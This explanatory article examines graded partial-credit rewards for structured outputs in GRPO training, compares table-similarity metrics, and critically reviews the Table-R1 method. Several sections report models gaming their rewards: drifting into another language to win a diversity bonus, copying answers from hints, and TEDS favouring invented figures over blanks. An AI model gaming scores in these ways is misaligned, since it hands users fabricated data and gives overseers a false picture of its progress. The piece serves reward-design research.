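# Graded partial-credit rewards for structured outputs and how models game them

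## Why right-or-wrong rewards can leave a model with nothing to learn from

A graded reward is a score between 0 and 1 that measures how close a model's output is to a reference answer. Engineers use these scores, also called partial credit or continuous rewards, when they train AI models by reinforcement learning to produce outputs with many parts, such as a table copied from an image into HTML, the transcription of a scanned page, a set of boxes around the objects in a photograph, or a function call that another program will run. A binary reward, by contrast, is 1 for a correct output and 0 for any other. It is simple and hard to dispute, but on a hard task nearly every output gets 0, which gives the training algorithm no basis for favouring one over another. A graded reward gives these outputs different scores. However, it also rewards outputs that are close to the reference according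 to the scoring formula but useless in practice, and training can push a model towards them.

### Learning from a group of attempts

The models here are language models, which take and write text, and vision-language models (VLMs), which also take images. They write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can yield different outputs. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), engineers give the model finished examples and train it to reproduce them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The model that generates these outputs is called the policy.

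A reward means little without something to compare it with, since a score of 0.7 is good on a blurred table full of merged cells but poor on a clean table of three rows. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) compare the reward with a second network's prediction of what the policy will earn on that input. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a self-published book built around failed training runs, points out that this second network is usually about as large as the policy and adds its own errors.

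Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, does not use the second network. It follows four steps for each input.

1. The policy produces a group of outputs. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; 8 or 16 is common.
2. A program gives each output a reward.
3. The algorithm works out each output's advantage: its reward r minus the group's mean m, divided by the group's standard deviation s, or A = (r − m) / s. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.
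4. The algorithm makes every token in an output with a positive advantage more probable, and every token in an output with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits how far a token's probability can move in one step, and a penalty keeps the policy near the model it started from.

If four outputs get rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct output gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.

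GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. If a model copies a table of sixty cells and gets one wrong, GRPO pushes all sixty cells in the same direction, including the wrong one. Neither a binary nor a graded reward shows which cell was wrong, and only comparison over many outputs gradually separates the tokens that helped from those that did not.

### When every output earns the same reward

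If all the rewards in a group are equal, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set the advantage to 0 in that case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, or add a tiny constant to the denominator, as *EmoGavel* (2026) does, which also makes the advantage 0. The reward then changes nothing in the model, and the computation used to produce and score the outputs is wasted. Reward sparsity means that this happens to almost all groups, usually because every output scores 0.

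How often this happens depends on the policy's chance of success, p. A reward that is either 0 or 1 equals its own square, so its variance (the mean of the square minus the square of the mean) is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variance peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and drops to 0.0475 when it succeeds 5% of the time. *Can GRPO Boost Complex Multimodal Table Understanding?* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the variance to explain why its models improved most when their starting accuracy was moderate.

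The variance describes the reward in general, whereas a training step sees only one small group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact chance that a group of G outputs is unanimous, and so yields no update: p^G + (1 − p)^G, the chance that all are right plus the chance that all are wrong. At a success rate of 5% and a group of four, the second term is 0.95 to the fourth power, or 81%, and the first is negligible. Out of a thousand such tables, about 815 would contribute nothing, after the model had written 3,260 outputs for them. The formula gives these shares for other cases:

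| Success rate | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Bay and Yearick also applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B over 64 attempts per problem. They calculated that 59% of groups of four and 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Big-Math mixes very easy problems with very hard ones, and its answers are not tables, but these figures suggest that the loss is large on ordinary training data as well as in contrived examples.

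Training can make it worse, because problems that the model has mastered produce groups that are all correct. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of outputs with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on binary rewards. Advantages are also zero when the policy never succeeds at a task. Verma's first serious run had a reward of exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, and the model learned nothing. In a later run, which trained a larger model on competition mathematics, about 70% of the steps had zero reward and zero loss. Verma nearly stopped it, then found that the remaining steps had a mean reward of 0.48 and that the model was improving. These results come from one practitioner's own logs, though the formula predicts both patterns.

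Engineers can address the problem without changing the reward. They can enlarge the group, but inputs the model rarely gets right need many more outputs. Bay and Yearick calculate that an input with a 5% success rate needs 69 outputs before the average update reaches 95% of the strength it would have with an unlimited group, while an input with a 50% success rate needs 11. *DAPO* (2025) proposes discarding groups whose outputs are all right or all wrong and sampling other inputs until the batch is full. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this trained fastest but took 3.5 times as much sampling. *EmoGavel* adds the correct answer to any group whose outputs are all wrong. Larger groups and resampling both rely on the policy succeeding sometimes, so on inputs where it never does, they add computation without helping.

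### Partial credit for outputs with parts

An output is structured when its parts must be arranged in a particular way. A table has cells in rows and columns, some spanning several columns, under headings that may have sub-headings. A page has paragraphs in a reading order. A function call has a name and named arguments, and an argument can contain a list of values. Most of these outputs must also follow a syntax. If a function call is missing one closing bracket, the receiving program may reject it even though every value is right.

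Binary rewards quickly become sparse on structured outputs. A model that copies each cell of a table correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, will copy a sixty-cell table perfectly in about 4.6% of attempts (0.95^60). A binary reward therefore treats it almost the same as a model that cannot read tables. Since a program can check each cell separately, the obvious remedy is to base the reward on the number of correct cells.

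GRPO can use graded rewards without modification because, as *SCOPE-RL* notes, its formula accepts any single number as a reward. Kang and colleagues, for instance, reward table transcription with a similarity score called TEDS, which compares two tables as trees of rows and cells. Suppose four attempts at a table score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 on a similar scale. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. (Some implementations, including the one in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), divide by G − 1 rather than G in the standard deviation, which changes the advantages to −0.87, −0.29, −0.29 and 1.44 but keeps their order.) A binary reward would have given all four attempts 0, so the group would have provided no learning signal.

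None of the four outputs is correct, though. The best one still gets an advantage of 1.67, close to the 1.73 that the one correct output got in the earlier example, so the algorithm will reinforce this wrong table almost as strongly as it would a correct one. This is what the designers intend if a table scoring 0.6 really is a step toward a correct table. But it may instead be a table with most of the text right and every figure shifted one column to the left, so that a reader would mistake one year's sales for another's. A graded reward has to rank all the wrong outputs sensibly, in addition to checking whether an output equals the reference, which is all an exact-match reward has to do.

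### Small differences at full strength

Late in training, the scores bunch together near the top, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences between them. If four outputs score 0.980, 0.980, 0.980 and 0.984, the mean is 0.981, the standard deviation is about 0.0017, and the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would give the same advantages, so a gap of 0.004, which might come from one character in one cell, pushes the model as hard as the gap between wrong and right.

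This happens because the formula subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Adding the same amount to every reward in a group therefore changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. The result keeps the relative spacing of the rewards but not their scale. The constant in the denominator is too small to prevent this, at one millionth in Verma's code. Binary rewards avoid this particular problem because the smallest difference they allow is already the difference between failure and success.

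A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. The advantages in the bunched group would then be −0.001 and 0.003, against −0.25 and 0.75 for the group with one real success, a ratio of 250 to 1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this change on chat responses scored by a learned reward model. Removing the division raised the trained model's length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 48.7% to 52.6%, but had little effect on mathematics with binary rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) likewise found only small differences on school mathematics when it altered the normalisation in several ways, though its runs were short and its model small. So the division seems to do most harm where scores are dense and unreliable. A table metric is dense, but these experiments do not show whether it is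 unreliable in the way a learned judge is.

Omitting the division also weakens the update from the rare success on a hard input. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with binary rewards, the success rate on the hardest quarter of problems reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

### Noise and gaming

Designers want a table transcription to be something like a copy that an accountant could use in place of the original. No formula computes whether a transcription meets that standard, so they train on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the true objective as r* and the proxy as r̃, and calls the difference between them the proxy gap. Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward without improving the result the designers want. The survey's definition is a little stricter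 and requires training to shift the policy systematically towards outputs that score high on the proxy while the true objective gets worse. Gaming does not require intent, because an algorithm that reinforces whatever scores above average will reinforce outputs that benefit from a flaw in the scoring if the model happens to produce any.

A binary reward is also a proxy, and models can game it, for instance by guessing a final answer and attaching reasoning that does not support it. Partial credit gives models more ways to game the reward because it rewards many more outputs.

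A reward can also be wrong without being gamed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality* models a reward as r = f + ε, where f is the output's real worth and ε is random error. If ε is unrelated to the output's content, it favours one sort of output on one input and a different sort on the next, and the errors cancel over many groups. Learning slows down, but the average reward on fresh outputs cannot keep rising unless f rises. A policy can game the reward only if the error depends on some feature of the output that the policy can learn to produce. A misprint in one reference table is just noise, but if a formula always gives longer tables a little extra, the policy can learn to write longer tables.

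In the same work, the designers wanted varied solutions to mathematics problems. In one experiment, they multiplied the reward for a correct answer by the share of the output's short word sequences that appeared in no other output in the group. The policy began writing in a different language or inserting remarks about the problem's difficulty. Single-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, against 23.4% for training on correctness alone. A drop of that size proves little by itself, but the designers identified the trick by reading the outputs.

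Scores are harder to interpret without such a reading. Verma trained a search agent on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer. The training reward held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward was no longer tracking correctness, but it had not risen, so these two numbers alone do not show that the model had learned to game F1.

Normalisation can also turn a slight bias in the scoring into a strong one. If the 0.004 difference in score within the bunched group favours different kinds of output at different times, the resulting updates cancel out, but if it always favours the same habit, they add up, each as strong as the update for a correct answer. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this in image generation, where a learned judge gives nearly identical scores to all the pictures in a group, and attributes the reward hacking in its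 experiments to the magnified differences. A flaw in a graded reward can therefore matter even if it is worth only a few thousandths of a point.

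## How tree edit distance scores a table

Tree-Edit-Distance-based Similarity (TEDS) is a widely used way to score a table that a program has copied from an image. *Image-based table recognition* (Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes, 2019) introduced it together with PubTabNet, a collection of 568,000 table images from biomedical articles, each paired with the same table in HTML. The paper proposed TEDS for comparing finished systems. Kang and colleagues, among others, later used it as a training reward, where flaws in the formula matter more.

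### From table to tree to number

HTML describes a table by nesting. A table element holds a head and a body, these hold rows, and the rows hold cells. Drawn as a tree, the table is the root and the cells are the leaves. Each cell also has a text and two numbers, its column span and row span, which give how many columns and rows it covers. The examples below all use one small table of sales figures, with the heading row placed in the body:

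| Region | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 41250 | 38769 |
| South | 52140 | 63987 |

Its tree has 14 nodes: the table, the body, three rows and nine cells.

TEDS measures how much editing would turn the model's tree into the reference tree. The edits have these costs:

- Inserting or deleting any node costs 1.
- Replacing a node with one of a different kind, such as a row with a cell, costs 1.
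- Replacing a cell with a cell that has a different column span or row span costs 1, whatever the texts are.
- Replacing a cell with a cell of the same spans costs the normalised edit distance between their texts: the fewest character changes that turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. This lies between 0 and 1.

The paper words two of these rules loosely. It calls the last cost a "similarity", which would give identical cells the highest cost, and, read literally, it assigns a cost of 1 to replacing one row with another. The public code uses the distance and sets the cost of replacing one row with another to 0.

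Many sequences of edits can lead from one tree to the other. An algorithm finds the cheapest, and its total cost is the edit distance. The score is then

TEDS(A, B) = 1 − EditDist(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|)

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of nodes in the two trees.

Suppose the model writes 47250 instead of 41250. One character in five is wrong, so the error adds 0.2 to the edit distance and the table scores 1 − 0.2/14 = 0.986. If the model leaves out the South row, the row node and its three cells are missing, which adds 4, and the score is 1 − 4/14 = 0.71. If it produces the right grid but leaves every cell blank, each of the nine cells adds 1 and the score is 1 − 9/14 = 0.36.

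The public code leaves the table element itself out of the node count, which gives 13 nodes for this table and a score of 0.31 for the blank grid. Some evaluation scripts also strip out the head and body tags first, which gives 12 nodes and a score of 0.25. These differences don't matter as long as the scores being compared come from the same script.

Another quirk in the code matters more for training. It counts formatting tags inside cells, such as italics, as nodes, but the edit distance treats them as part of the cell's text, and a cell can never add more than 1 to the distance. A blank grid with 50 empty pairs of italic tags in one cell would have 63 nodes by this count and score 1 − 9/63 = 0.86. This follows from the code and is not a reported case of gaming, but anyone who trains on TEDS would do well to count only the nodes that the comparison uses.

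### Why TEDS replaced an older measure

Earlier competitions scored tables by adjacency relations. A program listed every pair of neighbouring non-empty cells ("North" is directly left of "41250") and compared the list with one from the reference table. The result was an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's pairs that are right with the share of the reference pairs that the model found. Zhong and colleagues argued that this method misses many displaced cells, because it looks only at immediate neighbours and skips empty cells. They also objected that it requires exact matches, so one wrong character spoils every pair containing that cell.

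"Image-based table recognition: data, model, and evaluation" compares how TEDS and the adjacency score respond to two kinds of damage to the tables in PubTabNet's validation set. The first test shifted cells of the first row down, each further than the one before, and filled the gaps with empty cells. With 90% of the row shifted, the headings ran diagonally across the table. The adjacency score was still nearly 80%, while TEDS had dropped by 60%. The second test changed characters at random. Changing 10% of them cut the adjacency score by more than 70%, whereas TEDS fell steadily from 90% to 40% as the share of changed characters rose from 10% to 90%.

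This is good evidence that TEDS improves on adjacency relations, but both tests target known faults of the older measure, and neither includes human ratings of the damage. One example table in the paper scores 93.2% with 10% of its characters changed, although 6.30 has become "a.30" and 10.07 has become "1a.07". A table with 90% of its characters wrong still scores about 40% because its grid is intact.

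### What earns credit

An empty grid's score depends on its shape. A grid with r rows and c columns has 2 + r + rc nodes, and leaving every cell blank adds rc to the edit distance, so the score is (2 + r) / (2 + r + rc). A blank grid of ten rows and ten columns gets 0.11, while one of ten rows and two columns gets 0.38. GRPO cancels out credit that every output in a group receives, so the empty grid is a problem only when the other attempts score no better, which can happen with a model that struggles with layout. If such a model reads all nine texts of the sales table correctly but writes them as nine rows of one cell each, the shortest repair deletes nine row nodes and inserts three. The larger tree has 20 nodes, so the score is 1 − 12/20 = 0.40, only slightly more than the 0.36 for an empty grid with three rows and three columns.

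TEDS also rewards guessing. If the model cannot read 41250 and leaves the cell blank, it adds 1 to the edit distance. If it writes 40000, it adds only 0.6, because the first and last digits happen to match. When the reference cell has text, a wrong guess never adds more than a blank, so training on TEDS favours plausible invented figures over gaps, even though a reader would notice a gap and might well trust an invented figure. A cell with the wrong span also adds 1, the maximum for any cell, regardless of the text the model writes in it.

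The penalty for misread text depends on how many characters differ, not on what they mean. If the model swaps the headings 2023 and 2024, every sales figure ends up under the wrong year, but the table still scores 0.964 because only one of the four characters in each heading is wrong. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for document-reading software, gives the example of a 2.0% interest rate copied as 0.2%, which could badly distort a financial model. Under TEDS, the penalty for that error is half a cell. In an example from Zhong and colleagues' own showcase, their model scored 99.8% on a table about embryo development, and its only mistake was to turn the column heading "PF" into "PC".

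Large tables dilute such errors further. A table of ten rows and ten columns has 112 nodes, so one wrong digit in a five-digit number leaves a score of 0.998. Real tables are often large. *Hierarchical Modeling Approach to Fast and Accurate Table Recognition* (2025) gives an average of 65 cells per table in PubTabNet's training data, with 13 characters per cell. In a table with 13 rows of five such cells, one wrong character lowers the score by about 0.001. Dilution also helps when the reference contains a misprint, because a correct output's score falls by the same small amount. *GriTS* (Smock, Pesala and Abraham, 2022) gives this robustness to flawed references as a reason to prefer partial scores to exact match.

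GRPO can magnify a score difference of 0.001 to full strength, but only if the outputs in the group don't also differ in something that affects the score more. If they do, the larger difference mostly determines which outputs it reinforces.

### When the same table gets two scores

TEDS also penalizes differences in markup. HTML has two tags for cells, `td` for ordinary cells and `th` for headings, and TEDS treats them as different kinds of node. A perfect copy of the sales table with its three headings marked `th` scores 1 − 3/14 = 0.79 against a reference that uses `td` throughout. Putting the heading row in a separate head section, when the reference has only a body, requires three edits in a tree of 15 nodes and gives 0.80. If a group of four outputs contains two perfect copies that use `th` and two that use `td` but have a wrong digit, the perfect copies get an advantage of −1 and the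 faulty ones get +1, so GRPO reinforces the wrong digit.

Zhong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by rewriting every heading cell in PubTabNet as `td`. The public code depends on that choice because it reads text and spans only from `td` cells. If the reference and the output both use `th`, a model could write any text in the headings without changing the score.

*StrucTab* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that formulas cause similar trouble. In LaTeX, a typesetting language that many models use for mathematics, `x^2` and `x^{2}` print identically. They differ by two of five characters, so the penalty for writing one instead of the other is 0.4, twice the penalty for the wrong digit in the sales figure.

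In *Beyond String Matching*, Horn and Keuper (2026) found many such differences in the output of document parsers, which turn PDF pages into text and tables. Some parsers write "N/A" in place of a dash. TEDS deducts a whole cell for that, but only a quarter of a cell for losing the minus sign in −2.8. Three people rated 518 pairs of reference and copy from 0 to 10 for how well the copy preserved the meaning. TEDS correlated at 0.68 with their average rating. Each rater correlated with the average of the other two at a mean of 0.89, so disagreement among the raters does not explain most of the shortfall.

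The study used scientific tables with LaTeX sources, and the parsers wrote in several formats, so the notation probably varied more than it would in a training run where the model has already learned the reference's style. TEDS may agree more closely with human judgments in such a run, but it would still deduct little for a lost minus sign.

Horn and Keuper also had language models grade the copies against the references, and the best of them reached correlations of about 0.93 with the human ratings. Such high correlations don't establish that a judge is safe to use as a reward. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) argues against relying on judges that see only the image and the copy, without a reference.

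### Variants and what they repair

Structure-only TEDS, which appears in papers as TEDS-S, S-TEDS or TEDS-Struct, compares the two trees with all text removed, so misread characters and alternative notations don't affect the score. This is useful for studying layout separately. It would fail as the only reward, because a blank grid with the right layout scores 1. As a compromise, *Evaluating Table Structure Recognition* (2022) compares the cells' positions in the image instead of their text. For each cell, it adds to the edit distance 1 minus the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted and true boxes. IoU is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A blank cell then has to be in the right place to earn full credit, but the model has to output coordinates as well as HTML.

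*LIFT* (Khaitan and Tiwari, 2026) divides the edit distance by the sum of the two tree sizes and counts any change to a text as one whole edit. Deleting one tree entirely and inserting the other takes that many edits, so the score cannot fall below 0. If the distance is divided by the size of the larger tree instead, the score can be negative for trees of some shapes. Counting whole edits also means that a wrong digit lowers the score as much as a blank cell. However, the bigger denominator raises the scores of bad tables, and the blank grid now gets 0.68. TEDS values from the two formulas are therefore not comparable.

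Smock and colleagues, at Microsoft, gave up the tree altogether. Their metric, grid table similarity (GriTS), writes each table as a grid in which a merged cell repeats its content at every position it covers. A program then selects rows and columns from both grids, keeping their order, so that the cells in corresponding positions are as similar as possible. With f as the similarity of two matched cells, from 0 to 1, and |A| and |B| now as the numbers of grid positions, the score is

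GriTS = 2 × (sum of f over matched cells) / (|A| + |B|)

No known method finds the best selection quickly for large tables, so the program aligns the rows and columns separately. This gives upper and lower bounds on the true score, and Smock and colleagues found almost no difference between the two bounds on a large dataset. GriTS has three versions. GriTS-Con compares cell text by the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order. GriTS-Top compares spans, and GriTS-Loc compares boxes in the image.

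GriTS-Con scores only the cells, so a blank grid gets 0. It also gives rows and columns equal weight. Losing one row or one column of the sales table gives 0.80, whereas TEDS gives 0.71 for the row and 0.79 for the column, because losing a row also removes its row node. GriTS ignores heading tags, as *PubTables-v2* (2025) notes, so the choice between `td` and `th` doesn't affect the score. Large tables still dilute errors, and the wrong digit in the larger table again scores 0.998. GriTS-Con's agreement with Horn and Keuper's raters was 0.70, only slightly better than that of TEDS.

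Zhang and colleagues, whose company makes the document parser LlamaParse, object that both TEDS and GriTS give headings too little weight. Both scores fall steeply when two whole columns are swapped, headings included, even though every figure stays under the right year. They fall only slightly when just the headings are swapped, which puts the figures in both columns under the wrong years. Their alternative, TableRecordMatch, treats each row below the headings as a record and labels each value with its column heading. It pairs the model's records with the reference records, in any order, and scores each pair by the share of labels whose values match exactly. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of records in the longer table.

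Applied to the sales table, the definitions give these scores:

| Model's output | TEDS | TEDS, structure only | TEDS, summed sizes | GriTS-Con | TableRecordMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell blank | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| South row missing | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One wrong digit | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Year headings exchanged | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
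| Year columns exchanged, headings included | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Perfect copy, headings marked `th` | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only TableRecordMatch scores the harmless swap of columns higher than the harmful swap of headings. But it gives no partial credit within cells, so a number with one wrong digit scores no higher than a blank. It also handles some layouts badly, such as tables with headings along the top and down the side. Zhang and colleagues use GriTS alone for those tables and average the GriTS and TableRecordMatch scores for all others.

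## Table-R1: training a vision-language model on table similarity

Table-R1 is a training method that uses TEDS as a reward. Kang and colleagues presented it in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Their aim was a vision-language model that answers questions about a picture of a table, and they trained it to transcribe tables as a step towards that. They measured transcription and question answering separately, so their results show both what the graded reward did to the score it was built on and what it did to the answers. (An unrelated method, *Table-R1* (2025), which trains models to find the region of a table that a question concerns, has the same name.)

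### The pilot study

Kang and colleagues began with binary rewards. They used GRPO to train four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of language models, on TabMWP, a set of school math problems that come with tables. The last column below is calculated from their scores.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.4% | 28.7% | 7.3 | 9% |
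| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 44.0% | 12.8 | 19% |
| 3 billion | 55.2% | 87.6% | 32.4 | 72% |
| 7 billion | 81.8% | 91.2% | 9.4 | 52% |

The paper explains the pattern by the variance of a binary reward, which peaks at a success rate of 50%, but the variances match the gains only loosely. The variance for the 1.5-billion model is only 13% lower than for the 3-billion model, but its gain was less than half as large. The smallest model had a higher variance than the largest (0.168 against 0.149) but gained less. The variance formula also applies to one question at a time, whereas these figures are averages over a whole dataset. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has an average accuracy of 50%, but it learns nothing because its outputs for each problem are either all right or all wrong.

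Model size is an obvious rival explanation, because each model in the pilot was both larger than the last and more accurate at the start. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics, also with GRPO and binary rewards. They found that the error rate L falls with the amount of training data or computation X roughly as

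log L = −k · log X + E

where E is a constant for each model and k measures how efficiently it learns. Each doubling of X therefore divides the error rate by the same factor. The value of k grew with model size, though less steeply beyond 32 billion parameters, and the Llama 3 family showed the same pattern. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) reports something similar for function calls: the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters improved little, and larger ones improved much more.

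Size alone would thus predict most of the pilot's result, in which the two small models removed few of their errors and the two large ones removed more than half. It would not predict that the 3-billion model removed a larger share than the 7-billion one. A ceiling on accuracy might explain that, since the best TabMWP score in the paper is 92.6% and the 7-billion model was already at 91.2%. But Tan and colleagues' results don't isolate size either, because their larger models also started higher. Separating size from starting accuracy would require models of the same size that start from different accuracies. The main experiments come closer to that than the pilot does.

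### Three stages of training

For the main experiments, Kang and colleagues trained two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. They drew 8,000 questions from each of four datasets: TabMWP, this time with the tables as images; WTQ, which has questions about Wikipedia tables; HiTab, whose tables have headings with sub-headings; and TabFact, where the task is to judge whether a table supports a statement. They used two more datasets only for testing: TAT-QA, which has questions about financial reports, and InfoTabs, which has the same kind of task as TabFact.

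Training had three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** The model went through supervised fine-tuning on table transcriptions and on worked solutions to questions.
2. **Transcription with TEDS as the reward.** The model received a table image and one of 20 wordings of an instruction to transcribe it, and wrote the table in Markdown or HTML without any reasoning. The reward was the TEDS score against the reference and nothing else.
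3. **Hint completion.** The model received a question together with the first steps of a correct solution and had to finish it. It earned one point for a correct final answer and one for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required tags.

The second and third stages used GRPO with four outputs per input and went through the data twice. A penalty kept the model close to its state after the warm-up.

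Length limits may have affected the second stage. Kang and colleagues removed tables with transcriptions longer than 2,048 tokens, but they give a maximum sequence length of 1,024 tokens for reinforcement learning. If that maximum applied to transcriptions, the model could not finish the longest tables and could earn credit only for the rows that fit.

### What the TEDS stage changed

The clearest test used the 2-billion-parameter model on TabMWP. After the warm-up, its transcriptions had an average TEDS of 0.51 and it answered 60.2% of questions correctly. The TEDS stage raised average TEDS to 0.80, while accuracy fell to 58.7%. When Kang and colleagues instead gave the model further supervised training on transcription, average TEDS reached 0.84 but accuracy fell to 14.3%.

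Table-R1 concludes that GRPO is the more balanced way to teach transcription, which is plausible because GRPO only shifts probability among outputs the model already produces, and the penalty limits how far the model can drift. Supervised training had no such penalty here. However, the 14.3% accuracy was measured before the third stage, hint completion. After long training on transcription alone, a model may well answer a question by copying out the table, and hint completion might have fixed this quickly. The paper has no run in which hint completion follows the extra supervised training, so it doesn't show which route leads to the better finished model.

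Kang and colleagues also trained the 2-billion-parameter model without the second stage. The TEDS scores below compare that version with the untrained model and the full method.

| Dataset | Untrained | Without the TEDS stage | All three stages | Effect of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabMWP | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| HiTab | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| WTQ | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
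| TabFact | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| TAT-QA (test only) | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| InfoTabs (test only) | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

The graded reward improved transcription on every dataset, including the two that the model had not trained on. But on every dataset except TabMWP, training without the graded reward produced more than half of the gain over the untrained model.

The TEDS stage hardly changed answer accuracy. Leaving it out lowered the average on the three question-answering datasets used in training from 51.4% to 50.6%. (The paper's main results imply 51.6% for the full method, which makes the loss about one point.) Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on TAT-QA and by 0.7 points on each of the two fact-checking datasets. Each setting has only one score, with no repeated runs, so differences this small could easily be chance. The difference was small even on TabMWP, where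 transcription improved most. In a separate comparison, the full method reached 83.2% on that dataset, and a warm-up followed directly by hint completion reached 83.0%.

One likely reason is that the model never had to use its transcription, since it could answer questions from the image without writing the table out first. Kang and colleagues sorted the model's mistakes into five kinds and found that basic arithmetic errors, which better transcription would not fix, were the most common. Trouble with complex tables, such as those with merged cells or very many rows, came next, followed by misread conditions such as "at least".

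Some of the rise in TEDS may also have come from the model adopting the reference's notation rather than reading tables better. That change would make its transcriptions tidier without helping it find the right cell when answering a question.

On TAT-QA, training raised the 2-billion-parameter model's transcription score, TEDS, from 0.47 to 0.70, but the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 30.4% to 26.4%. Anyone who followed only TEDS would have thought the model was getting better at financial tables. The TEDS stage does not seem to have caused the drop in accuracy, because accuracy was 26.2% without it. Accuracy was only 19.7% after supervised fine-tuning alone, which points to the warm-up as the cause.

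### Hint completion

The third stage did far more for the answers. Without it, average accuracy on the three question-answering datasets was 36.3% instead of 51.4%, a loss of 15.1 points. (The paper prints 19.7, which doesn't match its own scores.)

The reward in this stage only checks the final answer and the format. Kang and colleagues call it fine-grained, but their limitations section describes it as coarse and binary. The amount of help given to the model being trained does vary by degrees. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o expand short solutions into longer chains of steps, then cut each chain at a random point, gave the model being trained the part before the cut, and had it write the rest. By default, they made three exercises from each solution, each with a different cut.

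This reduces reward sparsity by making success more likely, without making the reward less strict. Suppose a solution has four steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem in 6.25% of attempts, and in 77% of groups of four attempts, all four get the same reward. If the hint supplies the first two steps, the model succeeds in 25% of attempts, and only 32% of groups have identical rewards.

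The idea predates Table-R1. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that starts the model partway along a correct solution and rewards only the outcome. The method makes problems harder by moving the starting point further from the answer.

On TabMWP, a warm-up on complete solutions followed by ordinary GRPO raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.2% to 76.4%. With hint-completion exercises in both stages, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 83.0%. Cutting every solution three times also creates more training examples, but these seem to explain only a small part of the difference, because accuracy was still about 81.5% when Kang and colleagues cut each solution once.

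Hints can make a reward easy to game if they reveal too much of the solution. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, trained a model that was always given the full reference solution as a hint. The model gamed an ordinary right-or-wrong reward by copying the answer from the hint in a few tokens. Its training reward rose quickly, but it did poorly once the hint was gone. In a simulation by the same team, accuracy without the hint fell to 1%, the level of chance. Their own method reveals more of the solution when the model fails and less when it succeeds. It then trains the model to produce the successful answers from the question alone.

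*Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO* (Huang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) had already compared several ways of giving hints. Without hints, only 40% to 50% of the questions in a batch gave Qwen2-VL-7B anything to learn from, mostly because all its answers to the rest were wrong. Placing the hint in the question worked worse than placing it at the start of the model's answer, since test questions contain no hints. Hints of random length worked worse than the shortest hint that led to a correct answer. Table-R1 puts hints of random length in the question, so it uses the weaker option in both comparisons. Copying from hints can't explain its improvement, because the hints always leave at least the last step for the model to write, and the benchmark questions on which it improved come without worked solutions. Better-chosen hints might have improved the result, though.

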